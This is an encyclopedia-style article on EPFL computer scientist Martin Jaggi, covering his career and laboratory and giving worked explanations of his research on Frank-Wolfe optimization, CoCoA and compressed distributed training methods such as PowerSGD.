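# Martin Jaggi: career, optimization research and role in Swiss open AI models

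## Education, academic posts and the laboratory at EPFL

Martin Jaggi is a computer scientist and mathematician who works on machine learning. He is an associate professor at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and heads its Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory (MLO), according to his EPFL profile, *Martin Jaggi*. He also sits on the Steering Committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme on large AI models that EPFL and its sister university ETH Zurich launched in December 2023, and co-leads Apertus, the programme's fully open language model. His doctorate and much of his later research concern optimization, the mathematics of finding the best values for a set of adjustable numbers.

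### What optimization does in machine learning

A machine learning model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function takes these parameters and returns a single number, which is larger the further the model's predictions are from the training data. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest loss.

Suppose that a 1-kilogram parcel costs 2 francs to send and a 2-kilogram parcel costs 6, and that a simple model predicts the price as w times the weight. The loss, taken as the average of the squared errors, is f(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 6)²]. The gradient of a function is the vector of its slopes at a point. With one parameter it is a single slope, here 5w − 14. Moving a short way against the gradient lowers the loss. At w = 0 the slope is −14, and a step of one tenth of that in the opposite direction takes w to 1.4. The next two steps take it to 2.1 and 2.45. Each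 step halves the remaining distance to the best value, 2.8.

Computing the exact gradient is easy with two parcels, but with billions of pieces of text it means going through all of them before taking a single step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data. At w = 0, the first parcel alone gives a slope of −4 and the second a slope of −24. Either one is a poor estimate, but their average is the correct −14, so the errors cancel out over many random draws. Some noise remains even at the best value, 2.8, where the two parcels give slopes of 1.6 and −1.6, so SGD keeps jumping around that point unless the steps shrink.

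The parcel loss is also convex, which means that its graph is shaped like a bowl: a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below it. Convex optimization minimizes such a function over a set without dents. Every local minimum is then a global one, so a method can stop when it finds no way down. The losses of neural networks have many hollows of different depths, and the theory usually guarantees only a point where the gradient is close to zero. Jaggi's doctoral thesis deals with the convex case. His laboratory also works on the harder, non-convex case, which EPFL's *El Mahdi Chayti* lists among the research interests of one of his current doctoral students.

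### ETH Zurich and the postdoctoral years

Jaggi took a master's degree in mathematics at ETH Zurich, followed by a doctorate there in machine learning and optimization. His thesis, *Sparse convex optimization methods for machine learning* (2011, ETH dissertation number 20013), is about minimizing convex functions with solutions built from few elements. He defended it on 4 October 2011. His defence slides (Jaggi, 2011) list Emo Welzl as examiner and Bernd Gärtner, Elad Hazan, Joachim Giesen and Joachim Buhmann as co-examiners.

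Gärtner and Giesen were co-authors of Jaggi's, and Hazan had published an algorithm for matrix problems in 2008 that the slides list among the thesis's predecessors. Two of the results Jaggi presented that day had already appeared in 2010, before he had his doctorate. He published one with Marek Sulovský at the International Conference on Machine Learning and the other with Giesen and Sören Laue at the European Symposium on Algorithms, a theoretical computer science conference.

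Jaggi then held three postdoctoral posts, at École Polytechnique in Paris, at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science, and again at ETH Zurich. EPFL's profile gives no dates or hosts, but it lists ETH Zurich first and Paris last, most likely in reverse chronological order. All three posts must fall between his defence in 2011 and his appointment at EPFL in 2016. Meetup's listings show that he hosted the seventh Züri Machine Learning Meetup, an evening of public talks, in 2014, which fits that order but doesn't confirm it. He also hosted the eighth, at the University of Zurich.

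### Appointment and promotion at EPFL

In 2016, the ETH Board, which governs both federal institutes of technology, appointed Jaggi tenure-track assistant professor of computer science and communication systems. The post was temporary but could become permanent after a review. EPFL (2016) announced him as one of six new professors, citing the promise of machine learning, which it called a "relatively new field", for a wide range of sciences. Neither this announcement nor a separate EPFL notice, *Martin Jaggi named Tenure Track Assistant Professor in IC* (2016), gives his start date, but he was in post by the end of January 2017, when he co-chaired a conference in Lausanne as an EPFL professor.

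At its meeting of 8 and 9 March 2023, the ETH Board promoted Jaggi to associate professor on the application of EPFL's president, Martin Vetterli. In its announcement, *24 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023), the Board placed his research between the theoretical foundations of machine learning and its concrete applications. It said that famous multinationals and smaller Swiss companies use his "scalable and decentralised models", but named no company or product. EPFL (2023) published the same wording, so its notice is not independent confirmation. The claim is plausible for someone who works on training methods, but a promotion announcement is a weak source for how widely industry uses them.

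Jaggi's EPFL profile and his page in the university's publication repository, *Jaggi, Martin*, list him as an associate professor, in line with the Board's decision. EPFL's search tool and *Prof. Martin Jaggi*, a page from INSAIT, a computer science institute in Sofia, still list him as a tenure-track assistant professor.

### The Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory

Jaggi's EPFL profile lists ten current doctoral students. The laboratory's members page lists ten graduated doctoral students and nine former postdocs, along with where each went. Ten of these nineteen hold faculty posts or are about to start one.

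| Name | Role in the laboratory | Faculty post |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Stich | Postdoc | CISPA, Germany |
| Tatjana Chavdarova | Postdoc | CISPA, Germany |
| Aymeric Dieuleveut | Postdoc | École Polytechnique |
| Hadrien Hendrikx | Postdoc | INRIA Grenoble |
| Mary-Anne Hartley | Postdoc | EPFL, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard |
| Jing Zhou | Postdoc | Zhejiang University of Technology |
| Sai Praneeth Karimireddy | Doctoral student | University of Southern California |
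| Anastasia Koloskova | Doctoral student | University of Zurich (incoming) |
| Tao Lin | Doctoral student | Westlake University |
| Lie He | Doctoral student | Shanghai University of Finance and Economics |

The other six graduates went into industry. Thijs Vogels joined Microsoft Research, and Amirkeivan Mohtashami was on the way to Google Research. Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier went to Inceptive, Prakhar Gupta to Hexagon and Mario Drumond to CodeDepot, while Vinitra Swamy co-founded Scholé AI. Jaggi co-supervised Drumond and Swamy with a colleague. The page is slightly out of date. It still lists Atli Kosson as a current student, although Jaggi's profile lists Kosson as a past one. Some of the destinations may also be outdated.

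Many of these people passed through the laboratory more than once. Koloskova, Lin and He, three of the four graduates with faculty posts, all appear earlier in the list of former interns, engineers and research scholars. Hendrikx was a master's thesis student there before returning as a postdoc. This is a practical way for a young group to recruit, since a professor learns more about someone by watching them work for some months than by reading their application.

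The list of former master's students also gives some idea of the laboratory's links with companies. The telecommunications company Swisscom appears beside ten names, the computer accessories maker Logitech beside five and the drug company Novartis beside three. These entries are evidence only of contact, since it is unclear whether the firms hosted the students' theses or hired the students afterwards.

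The joint papers listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, show the range of the laboratory's subjects by 2023. Some remain close to Jaggi's training. He worked with Chayti and Nikita Doikov on optimization methods that use the curvature of a function as well as its slopes, and with Mohtashami and Stich on the effect of taking large steps. With Vogels and Hendrikx, he studied decentralized training, in which machines exchange information only with their neighbours. Jaggi also wrote with Karimireddy, He and Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley on federated learning, in which participants train a model together while each keeps its own data.

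Other papers from the same year have little to do with optimization theory. Hartley, Chavdarova and Jaggi worked with many others on *DeepBreath*, a system that detects respiratory disease from lung recordings, and studied it in 572 child outpatients in five countries. Hartley and Jaggi also worked with Antoine Bosselut on *MEDITRON-70B*, a large language model (LLM) for medicine. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Mohtashami, Matteo Pagliardini and François Fleuret, who supervises Pagliardini jointly with Jaggi, worked on ways for LLMs to handle longer texts. By 2025 the laboratory was also studying how to select training text in many languages. ML Anthology's *Jaggi, Martin* lists a paper on this by Bettina Messmer, Vinko Sabolčec and Jaggi at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Such research is directly useful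 for building multilingual models such as Apertus.

### Teaching, honours and community work

At EPFL, Jaggi teaches CS-439, *Optimization for machine learning*, which covers modern optimization methods and how well they scale to large datasets, in theory and in code. He also teaches CS-723, a course on machine learning systems in which students read, review and present recent papers. His profile lists a Google Faculty Research Award from 2017 and the Credit Suisse Award for Best Teaching from 2021. The ETH Board described him as "multi-award-winning" in 2023 without naming the awards.

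He joined NCCR MARVEL, a Swiss national research centre for the computational design of materials, in May 2017. The centre's *Martin Jaggi* page lists him as a group leader in its Horizontal Project 5 and links him to an incubator project in the centre's second phase.

His most visible work for the wider community was Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), a conference in Lausanne that the ETH Board credits him with co-founding. The first edition took place on 30 and 31 January 2017, and AMLD's programme lists Jaggi among the speakers. EPFL's *Applied machine learning brought together industry and academia* (2017) reported that he chaired it with two EPFL colleagues, Marcel Salathé and Robert West, and that it drew 450 participants. Speakers came from Facebook, Vodafone and Google as well as from universities. Two years later the third edition sold more than 2,000 tickets, and EPFL's *Machine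 learning helps tackle the world's "grand challenges"* (2019) still named Jaggi as an organizer. The ETH Board, which governs EPFL and so is not an independent judge, has since described the event as Europe's leading machine learning conference. Jaggi appears to have stepped back from running the conference, which is now called the AMLD Intelligence Summit. AMLD's site lists Salathé, Marie Gervier and Elodie Lamine as the organizing team.

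Jaggi and Fleuret also organized a smaller meeting for researchers on the EPFL campus on 7 November 2018. The programme, in Idiap's *Swiss Machine Learning Day 2018*, includes a talk by Cordonnier on "Sparsified SGD with Memory", a method that reduces the data machines send each other when they train a model together.

Jaggi is a Fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, as EPFL's list of local members confirms. The Lausanne unit was a founding member of the network and is based in the EPFL AI Center, according to ELLIS (2026). ELLIS's page *Martin Jaggi* lists his fields as foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks), natural language processing, and technology, media and democracy. The list does not include optimization, which was the subject of his doctorate and is still part of his laboratory's name.

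## Sparse convex optimization and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm

Jaggi's doctoral thesis is about minimizing a convex function while keeping its parameters inside a given set. Such constraints are common in machine learning. The Lasso, for example, fits a linear model while keeping the sum of the parameters' absolute values below a fixed number, which tends to make many parameters exactly zero.

A gradient step is calculated without using the limits, so it can land outside the set. The usual remedy is projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in the set. This is easy for some sets, but for others it takes more computation than the rest of the step. For instance, projecting a symmetric matrix onto the matrices without negative eigenvalues requires computing all its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, the basis of Jaggi's thesis, never leaves the set and so needs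 no projection.

### What Jaggi added to earlier work

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the algorithm in 1956, mainly for quadratic functions on sets described by linear inequalities. Others later extended it to general convex sets. In 2010 Kenneth Clarkson studied it on the probability simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. He related the solution's accuracy to its number of nonzero entries and proved that the duality gap, a computable upper limit on the error, becomes small. Hazan had published a similar algorithm for matrices in 2008.

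In *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps*, which consists of the first two chapters of his thesis, Jaggi (2011) credited these predecessors with the techniques of analysis and described his own work there as mostly "reviewing, re-interpreting and generalizing" theirs. But he also gave a simpler definition of the duality gap and extended Clarkson's guarantee from the simplex to any closed and bounded convex set. He proved how sparse a solution can be at a given accuracy for several kinds of problem, and gave the first algorithm with a convergence guarantee for matrices of bounded max-norm, one measure of a matrix's size. The thesis also uses the duality gap to follow the solution as the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the model simple changes.

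Two years later, *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe* (Jaggi, 2013) covered four versions of the algorithm with a single proof. Jaggi's 2011 guarantee for the duality gap had required a second round of steps of constant size, which the new proof made unnecessary. He also pointed out that stretching or skewing the set, with the function adjusted to match, does not affect the algorithm's progress. Most other methods are sensitive to such changes.

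### The algorithm and its guarantee

Let D be the allowed set, f the convex function and ∇f(x) its gradient at x. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries. Starting from any point x in D, the algorithm repeats two operations for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Find the point s in D for which ⟨s, ∇f(x)⟩ is smallest.
2. Move from x to (1 − γ)x + γs, where γ = 2/(k + 2).

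The first operation replaces f with its tangent plane at x and finds the lowest point of that plane over D. The second moves from x part of the way to that point. Because D is convex, the new point, a weighted average of two points in D, also lies in D. The step sizes γ are 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. They have to shrink because the tangent plane approximates f well only near x.

How good it is depends on the curvature constant C_f. Take any x and s in D and any γ above 0 and up to 1, and let y = x + γ(s − x). C_f is the least upper bound, over all such choices, of

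(2/γ²) · [f(y) − f(x) − ⟨y − x, ∇f(x)⟩].

The expression in square brackets is the height of f above its tangent plane. A linear function has C_f = 0. Jaggi's 2011 definition leaves out the factor 2, so the same error bound has a coefficient twice as large there.

The duality gap is g(x) = ⟨x − s, ∇f(x)⟩, with s from the first operation, so it takes almost no extra computation. A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so the plane's minimum over D, which is f(x) − g(x), can't exceed the optimal value f(x*). Rearranging gives f(x) − f(x*) ≤ g(x). A user who wants an error below 0.01 can stop as soon as the gap is below 0.01, without knowing f(x*).

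Jaggi proved that after k ≥ 1 steps the error is at most 2C_f/(k + 2). Write h_k for the error after k steps. By the definition of C_f, one step gives

h_{k+1} ≤ h_k − γg(x) + γ²C_f/2.

Since the gap is at least as large as the error, this implies h_{k+1} ≤ (1 − γ)h_k + γ²C_f/2. In the first step γ = 1, so h_1 ≤ C_f/2, which is within the bound of 2C_f/3. If the bound holds after k steps, substituting it and γ = 2/(k + 2) gives h_{k+1} ≤ 2C_f(k + 1)/(k + 2)². This is less than 2C_f/(k + 3), because (k + 1)(k + 3) is less than (k + 2)², so the bound also holds after k + 1 steps.

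The duality gap has a similar guarantee. Among the first K ≥ 2 steps, at least one produces a point with a gap of at most 6.75C_f/(K + 2).

### A worked example

For example, on the probability simplex in three dimensions, f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² has its minimum at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where its value is 1/3. The gradient is 2x. A linear function on the simplex is always smallest at a corner, so the first operation finds the smallest entry of the gradient and chooses the corner with a 1 in that place.

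At (1, 0, 0) the gradient is (2, 0, 0). Its second and third entries tie for smallest, so the algorithm may choose either. If it chooses the second, γ = 1 moves it to (0, 1, 0). There the first and third entries tie, and choosing the third with γ = 2/3 leads to (0, 1/3, 2/3). The first entry of the gradient is now the smallest, and γ = 1/2 leads to (1/2, 1/6, 1/3).

For this function C_f = 4, so the error bound is 8/(k + 2).

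| Steps k | Point | Value | True error | Duality gap | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | – |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| 2 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 5/9 | 2/9 | 10/9 | 2 |
| 3 | (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) | 7/18 | 1/18 | 4/9 | 8/5 |

At the last point the gradient is (1, 1/3, 2/3). Its inner product with the point is 7/9 and its smallest entry is 1/3, so the gap is 7/9 − 1/3 = 4/9. This is eight times the true error of 1/18, but much closer to it than the bound of 8/5 known in advance.

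The first step gained nothing because γ = 1 was too long. Line search instead picks the best γ between 0 and 1 at every step. Here it would go from (1, 0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) and then to the optimum. The general guarantee stays the same, but line search often helps in practice.

### Why few nonzero entries limit accuracy

Each Frank-Wolfe step on the simplex makes at most one more entry nonzero, so after k steps from a corner, at most k + 1 entries are nonzero, however many dimensions there are. The same holds for the Lasso's constraint set, where the algorithm picks the entry of the gradient with the largest absolute value. A model with few nonzero parameters takes less memory to store and is easier to interpret.

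Restricting a solution to few nonzero entries can make it less accurate. An example is minimizing the sum of squares of n entries that must sum to 1. With only k nonzero entries, the minimum is k · (1/k)² = 1/k, reached by setting each of them to 1/k. The minimum over all n entries is 1/n, so the error is at least 1/k − 1/n. In 1,000 dimensions, a solution with ten nonzero entries has an error of at least 0.099, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes at least 91 nonzero entries.

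This limit applies to every method because it depends only on the number of nonzero entries. In general, an error of ε can require about 1/ε nonzero entries, and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm never needs more than a constant multiple of that. But the constant can matter. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the bound guarantees an error of 0.01 only after 798 steps.

Pokutta's introduction to the field, *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), uses the same example to show that the general convergence rate can't be improved for methods that access the set only by minimizing linear functions over it. He also notes that the argument doesn't apply once the number of steps exceeds the dimension, and that with a well-chosen step size the algorithm solves this problem exactly in n − 1 steps.

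### Low-rank matrices

A low-rank matrix is the counterpart of a vector with few nonzero entries. A rank-one matrix is a column vector u times a row vector vᵀ, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. Low-rank matrices are useful for predicting missing ratings in a table of users and films, because a few factors, such as a taste for comedies, may explain most of the known ratings.

Limiting a matrix's rank directly makes the problem computationally hard, so researchers often limit its nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of its singular values. The matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 are exactly the weighted averages of rank-one matrices uvᵀ with u and v of length 1. The algorithm's first operation therefore has a rank-one solution uvᵀ, where u and v are the left and right singular vectors of −∇f for its largest singular value. Each step adds one rank-one matrix, so k steps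 raise the rank by at most k.

Projection onto this set normally requires a full singular value decomposition, which computes all the singular vectors. For 10,000 users and 1,000 films, this takes roughly 10 billion operations. If only 100,000 ratings are known, the gradient of the squared error has at most 100,000 nonzero entries. Standard methods approximate the leading pair of singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying the gradient by a vector, and each multiplication goes through those entries once. This approximation is good enough because Jaggi's guarantee allows inexact answers in the first operation.

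Competing methods that compute full decompositions need fewer steps, on the order of 1/√ε instead of 1/ε, but each step takes far more computation. Jaggi reported that his method beat the state of the art on standard datasets and could handle the ratings from the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve film recommendations. He also presented it as a theoretically justified variant of a popular heuristic that Simon Funk had described in a blog post during that competition. His 2010 paper with Sulovský was an earlier version of this work.

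The advantage depends on the set, and Jaggi wrote that neither approach needs less computation in general. The two coincide on a Euclidean ball, and for some matrix sets even the linear problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

### Slow convergence near the boundary

A convergence rate of 1/k is slow. Projected gradient descent converges linearly on strongly convex functions (those that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), meaning that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

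The Frank-Wolfe algorithm often fails to do this when the optimum lies on the boundary of the set. Suppose the best point is in the middle of one side of a triangle. Close to that side, the algorithm should move directly toward it, but it can only head for a corner, so it zigzags between the side's two corners, moving almost parallel to the side. This is a serious weakness in a method for sparse problems, because any point of the simplex with a zero entry lies on the boundary.

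Wolfe proposed a remedy in 1970. Besides moving towards a good corner, the algorithm can take an "away step", which reduces the weight of a bad corner that it chose earlier. Later work proved linear convergence, but with a speed that could become arbitrarily low for an optimum close to the boundary. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, removed this dependence for away steps and three other variants. Their theorem has three conditions:

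- The set is a polytope, the convex hull of finitely many points.
- The function is strongly convex, with a constant μ that measures its least curvature.
- The gradient doesn't change too abruptly, with a constant L that limits how fast it can change.

Each good step then reduces the error by at least a fraction ρ = (μ/4L)(δ/M)². M is the diameter of the polytope and δ is its pyramidal width, a measure of how thin it is in its thinnest direction. With away steps, at least half of all steps are good. The others remove a corner from the current average but are not guaranteed to reduce the error.

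The pairwise variant shifts weight from the worst corner in use to the best one. In the worked example, one pairwise step from (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) moves 1/6 from the first entry to the second and reaches the optimum. The variant often performs best in practice but has the weakest guarantee. For a polytope with ten corners, the theorem guarantees only one good step in about 10.9 million. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi called this bound extremely loose.

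The guaranteed speed also falls with the dimension. For the sum of squares on the simplex in 1,000 dimensions, ρ is 1/2,000, so halving the error may take almost 1,400 good steps. On a cube of the same dimension, ρ is 1/4,000,000. The theorem doesn't cover the nuclear-norm set, which has infinitely many extreme points and so is not a polytope.

The result also holds when f is not strongly convex, provided that f(x) = g(Ax) + ⟨b, x⟩ for a matrix A, a vector b and a strongly convex g. This includes Lasso problems with more parameters than measurements. One of the paper's two experiments used such a problem, with 500 parameters and 200 noisy measurements. The other used a problem with 660 variables, in which the task was to locate the same object across video frames. In both, the away-step and pairwise variants converged linearly and beat the original algorithm.

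### Structural support vector machines

In *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs* (2012), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2013, Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues addressed a different computational difficulty. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates classes by as wide a margin as possible. A structural SVM predicts a whole object, such as the sequence of letters in a handwritten word. The dual, an equivalent form of its training problem, has one variable for every possible output of every training example, so a single ten-letter word adds 26¹⁰ variables, or about 141 trillion.

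Projection is infeasible at this size, but the Frank-Wolfe algorithm remains practical. The variables for each training example lie in a simplex, and the best corner corresponds to the output that most violates the desired margin. In many applications, efficient search algorithms can find this output without listing every possible one. The program only has to store the outputs it has already found, or just the model's parameters.

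The original algorithm still has to search once for each of the n training examples before it can take a step. The block-coordinate version picks one example at random, searches for its best corner and updates only that example's variables. In the usual case it needs about as many steps as the original for the same guaranteed accuracy, and each step takes one search instead of n. Stochastic subgradient methods, close relatives of SGD, need equally little computation per step, but their users have to tune the step size. The block-coordinate version calculates the best step size with a simple formula, and an extra pass through the data gives the duality gap.

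The researchers tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten words (OCR) | 6,251 | 4,028 |
| Labelling words in sentences (CoNLL) | 8,936 | 1,643,026 |
| Matching words between two languages | 5,000 | 82 |

In most experiments, a version that averages the successive solutions reduced the training objective faster than all the competitors. Its lead was largest in the first few passes through the data and when the penalty on large parameters was small. The evidence that it also made better predictions on new data was weaker. An averaged subgradient method sometimes made slightly fewer errors there despite having the worst objective value, and Lacoste-Julien and colleagues could not explain why.

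### Use and assessment in recent work

Pokutta dates the revival of interest in Frank-Wolfe methods to around 2013 and cites both of Jaggi's papers from that year among the machine learning applications. He also lists applications in image processing, quantum physics and online learning, where data arrive one piece at a time. Pokutta modelled his convergence proof closely on Jaggi's.

Pokutta considers the slow worst-case rates "rarely an issue" in practice, because real problems tend to have helpful structure and the algorithm can adapt its step size to it. He develops such methods himself, so he is not a neutral judge. He also notes that Wolfe's lower bound for optima on the boundary applies only to step sizes at least as good as a standard short-step rule. It does not cover the simple choice γ = 2/(k + 2), for which the error shrinks like 1/k² in some of these cases.

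Researchers are still working on the weaknesses of the faster variants. *Linear Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm over Product Polytopes* (2025) builds on both papers with Lacoste-Julien and studies sets made up of several polytopes, as in the structural SVM. *Accelerated Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2025) seeks faster convergence that does not worsen in high dimensions. One of its methods reintroduces projection in a form that takes less computation. For matrices, this is a low-rank decomposition. After an initial phase, the method needs on the order of 1/√ε of these projections and linear problems, regardless of the dimension.

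## Training models across many machines with little communication

The algorithms in Jaggi's thesis save computation on a single computer. When many machines train a model together, exchanging results can take longer than computing them, and much of Jaggi's later research is about reducing this communication.

In data-parallel training, the usual arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the data. The machines then average their gradients and all take the same step. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so each step can require exchanging millions or billions of numbers. Every message also has a fixed delay. In *Communication-Efficient Distributed Dual Coordinate Ascent*, Jaggi, Smith and colleagues (2014) put this delay at around 250,000 nanoseconds on a standard network, compared with 100 nanoseconds to read from a computer's own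 memory.

In one experiment in *PowerSGD*, Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019) trained a language model on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), and each training step took 300 milliseconds. Their figures imply that communication took about 180 of those milliseconds.

### CoCoA: more work between messages

Training a separate model on each machine and averaging the models once at the end requires little communication, but the average is generally not the best model for the whole dataset, however well each machine trains its own. CoCoA, which Jaggi and colleagues proposed in 2014, lets the machines work longer between exchanges and still reach the overall optimum. Jaggi and his coauthor Thomas Hofmann were then at ETH Zurich. The other coauthors were Virginia Smith, Jonathan Terhorst, Sanjay Krishnan and Michael I. Jordan at Berkeley, and Martin Takáč at Lehigh University.

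CoCoA trains convex linear models, such as SVMs and logistic regression. Like the structural SVM, these have a dual problem, here with one variable αᵢ for each training example xᵢ. The model's parameters are a weighted sum of the examples, w = (1/λn) Σ αᵢxᵢ, where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Each machine is responsible for the variables of its own examples, so no two machines ever change the same variable. A round has three parts:

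1. Each machine starts from the shared w and improves its own variables one at a time, for H steps. It updates its local copy of w after every step.
2. It sends the total change in w, a single vector, to a central machine.
3. The central machine averages these changes and adds the result to the shared w.

Sending a vector after every local step would take H times as much communication. The machines can safely average their updates because the dual function they maximize is concave, like an upside-down bowl. Its value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points, so if each machine's update increases the function on its own, the averaged update does too.

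Jaggi and colleagues proved that with K machines, each round removes on average at least a fraction

(1 − Θ) · (1/K) · λnγ/(σ + λnγ)

of the remaining error. Θ is the share of its local error that a machine leaves uncorrected, γ measures the smoothness of the loss, and σ measures how much the data on different machines overlap. If four machines solve their local problems exactly and their data don't overlap at all (Θ = 0 and σ = 0), each round removes at least a quarter of the error.

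This guarantee requires a smooth loss, so it did not cover the experiments, which used SVMs, whose loss has a kink. On three datasets, spread over 4, 8 and 32 machines, CoCoA still came within 0.001 of the optimum about 25 times as fast, on average, as mini-batch versions of SGD and coordinate ascent, which process a whole batch of examples before updating the model. Local SGD, which updates the model within each batch, came closer to CoCoA's performance. CoCoA also has no step size to tune, and users can stop training when the duality gap is small enough.

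### Compression with error feedback

CoCoA depends on convexity, so it does not apply directly to neural networks. For these, Jaggi's group at EPFL mostly kept SGD and shortened the messages between machines. Top-k compression, for example, sends only the k gradient entries with the largest absolute values.

Suppose that the gradient is always (3, 2) and that a machine sends only the larger entry. It sends (3, 0) at every step and the second parameter never changes. Error feedback stores what compression left out and adds it to the next gradient before compressing again:

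| Step | Gradient plus memory | Message | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (6, 0) | (0, 2) |

After three steps, the machine has sent (9, 4) and stored (0, 2). These add up to (9, 6), the sum of the three gradients, so information is delayed but not lost.

The idea came from practice, where Frank Seide and colleagues used it in 2014 to train speech recognition networks with one-bit messages. In *Sparsified SGD with Memory* (2018), Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi proved that such methods converge. They compared the actual model with an imaginary one that has already received every update still held in the memory. The imaginary model takes ordinary SGD steps, and the memory stays small enough to keep the two models close.

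Their bound on the error after T steps has a leading term proportional to 1/T, the same as for SGD without compression. For a gradient with d entries, the compression ratio d/k appears only in terms that shrink like 1/T² and 1/T³, so it has little effect in a long run. The proof assumes a smooth and strongly convex function, stochastic gradients of bounded average size and step sizes that decrease on a set schedule. It covers only a single machine, although the method is meant to reduce communication between several.

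Stich and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression. On a dataset with 2,000 features, sending one entry per step reduced communication by a factor of about 1,000. On a second dataset, where most entries of the gradient were already zero, it reduced communication only about tenfold.

A year later, in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to the non-convex losses of neural networks. Their main example was signSGD, which sends only the sign of each gradient entry, using one bit instead of the usual 32. They showed that signSGD can move in the wrong direction even when the loss is a straight line. Suppose the true slope is 1/4, and the random estimates of it are 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. The estimates are correct on average, so SGD tends to move downhill. But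 three quarters of them are negative, so signSGD tends to move uphill.

With error feedback, and with the signs scaled by the average size of the entries, the method converges. The theorem holds for any compressor C that satisfies

‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖x‖²

for some δ above 0 and up to 1. Keeping the largest 1% of the entries gives δ = 0.01. The function must be smooth, and the stochastic gradients must be correct on average and of bounded average size. The method then reaches a point with a gradient close to zero at the same rate as SGD, once it has taken on the order of 1/δ² steps, which is 10,000 for δ = 0.01. Karimireddy and colleagues described this as compression "for free". That applies only to smooth functions: for convex functions with kinks, compression also worsens the leading term of their bound.

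They then trained the neural network ResNet18 to sort the small images of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. The batch size is the number of images used to compute each gradient estimate.

| Batch size | SGD with momentum | Scaled signSGD | With error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.35% | 73.14% | 74.43% |
| 32 | 76.22% | 73.18% | 75.43% |
| 8 | 74.91% | 38.56% | 74.27% |

Error feedback recovered most of the lost accuracy, and nearly all of it in the noisiest case. The study used only one worker, so its results are evidence about accuracy but not about training time.

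### PowerSGD

Shorter messages can still make training slower. Ordinary gradients are easy to add up along the way. Pairs of machines add their gradients at the same time, and then the pairs combine their sums. With this procedure, called all-reduce, communication time grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. Top-k messages from different machines contain different entries, so each machine has to collect and unpack all of them, which takes time proportional to the number of machines.

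PowerSGD, by Thijs Vogels, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and Jaggi, produces messages that machines can add. It treats the gradient of each layer of the network as a matrix M and approximates it by a low-rank product PQᵀ, in which P and Q have only r columns each. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 parameters and r = 2, the machines exchange 4,000 numbers instead of a million. A step works as follows:

1. Each machine multiplies its matrix M by the Q from the previous step. All-reduce averages the results to give P.
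2. Each machine makes the columns of P perpendicular and of length 1, and multiplies Mᵀ by P. All-reduce averages the results to give the new Q.
3. All machines use PQᵀ as the gradient, and each stores what its own M has lost for the next step.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm also finds its rank-one matrices by repeated multiplication. PowerSGD does only one round of multiplication per step, but it starts from the previous step's Q. Because the average gradient changes slowly, each round can build on the earlier ones.

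Vogels and colleagues ran their main tests on 16 GPUs in eight machines connected by a 10-gigabit network. The table shows the amount of data sent in one pass through the training set. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Task | Method | Data sent | Time per step | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | No compression | 1,023 MB | 312 ms | 94.3% correct |
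| | Top-k | 8 MB | 411 ms | 93.6% correct |
| | PowerSGD, rank 2 | 8 MB | 239 ms | 94.4% correct |
| Text (WikiText-2) | No compression | 7,730 MB | 300 ms | perplexity 91 |
| | PowerSGD, rank 1 | 25 MB | 131 ms | perplexity 102 |
| | PowerSGD, rank 4 | 64 MB | 134 ms | perplexity 91 |

Total training time fell by 24% for images and 55% for text. These savings are far smaller than the reduction in data sent because the computation takes as long as before. Error feedback was again important. A rank-2 method without it classified only 75.9% of the images correctly, even though its estimates were correct on average.

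The theoretical support for PowerSGD is weaker than the experimental evidence. Vogels and colleagues relied on an earlier theorem for error feedback, which requires every compressed gradient to keep a minimum share of the original. The best low-rank approximation may meet this requirement, but they gave only an informal argument that their faster approximation comes close to it. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) contains a theorem that PowerSGD can fail to converge, and proposes a modified version with a convergence guarantee.

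### Where compression saves little

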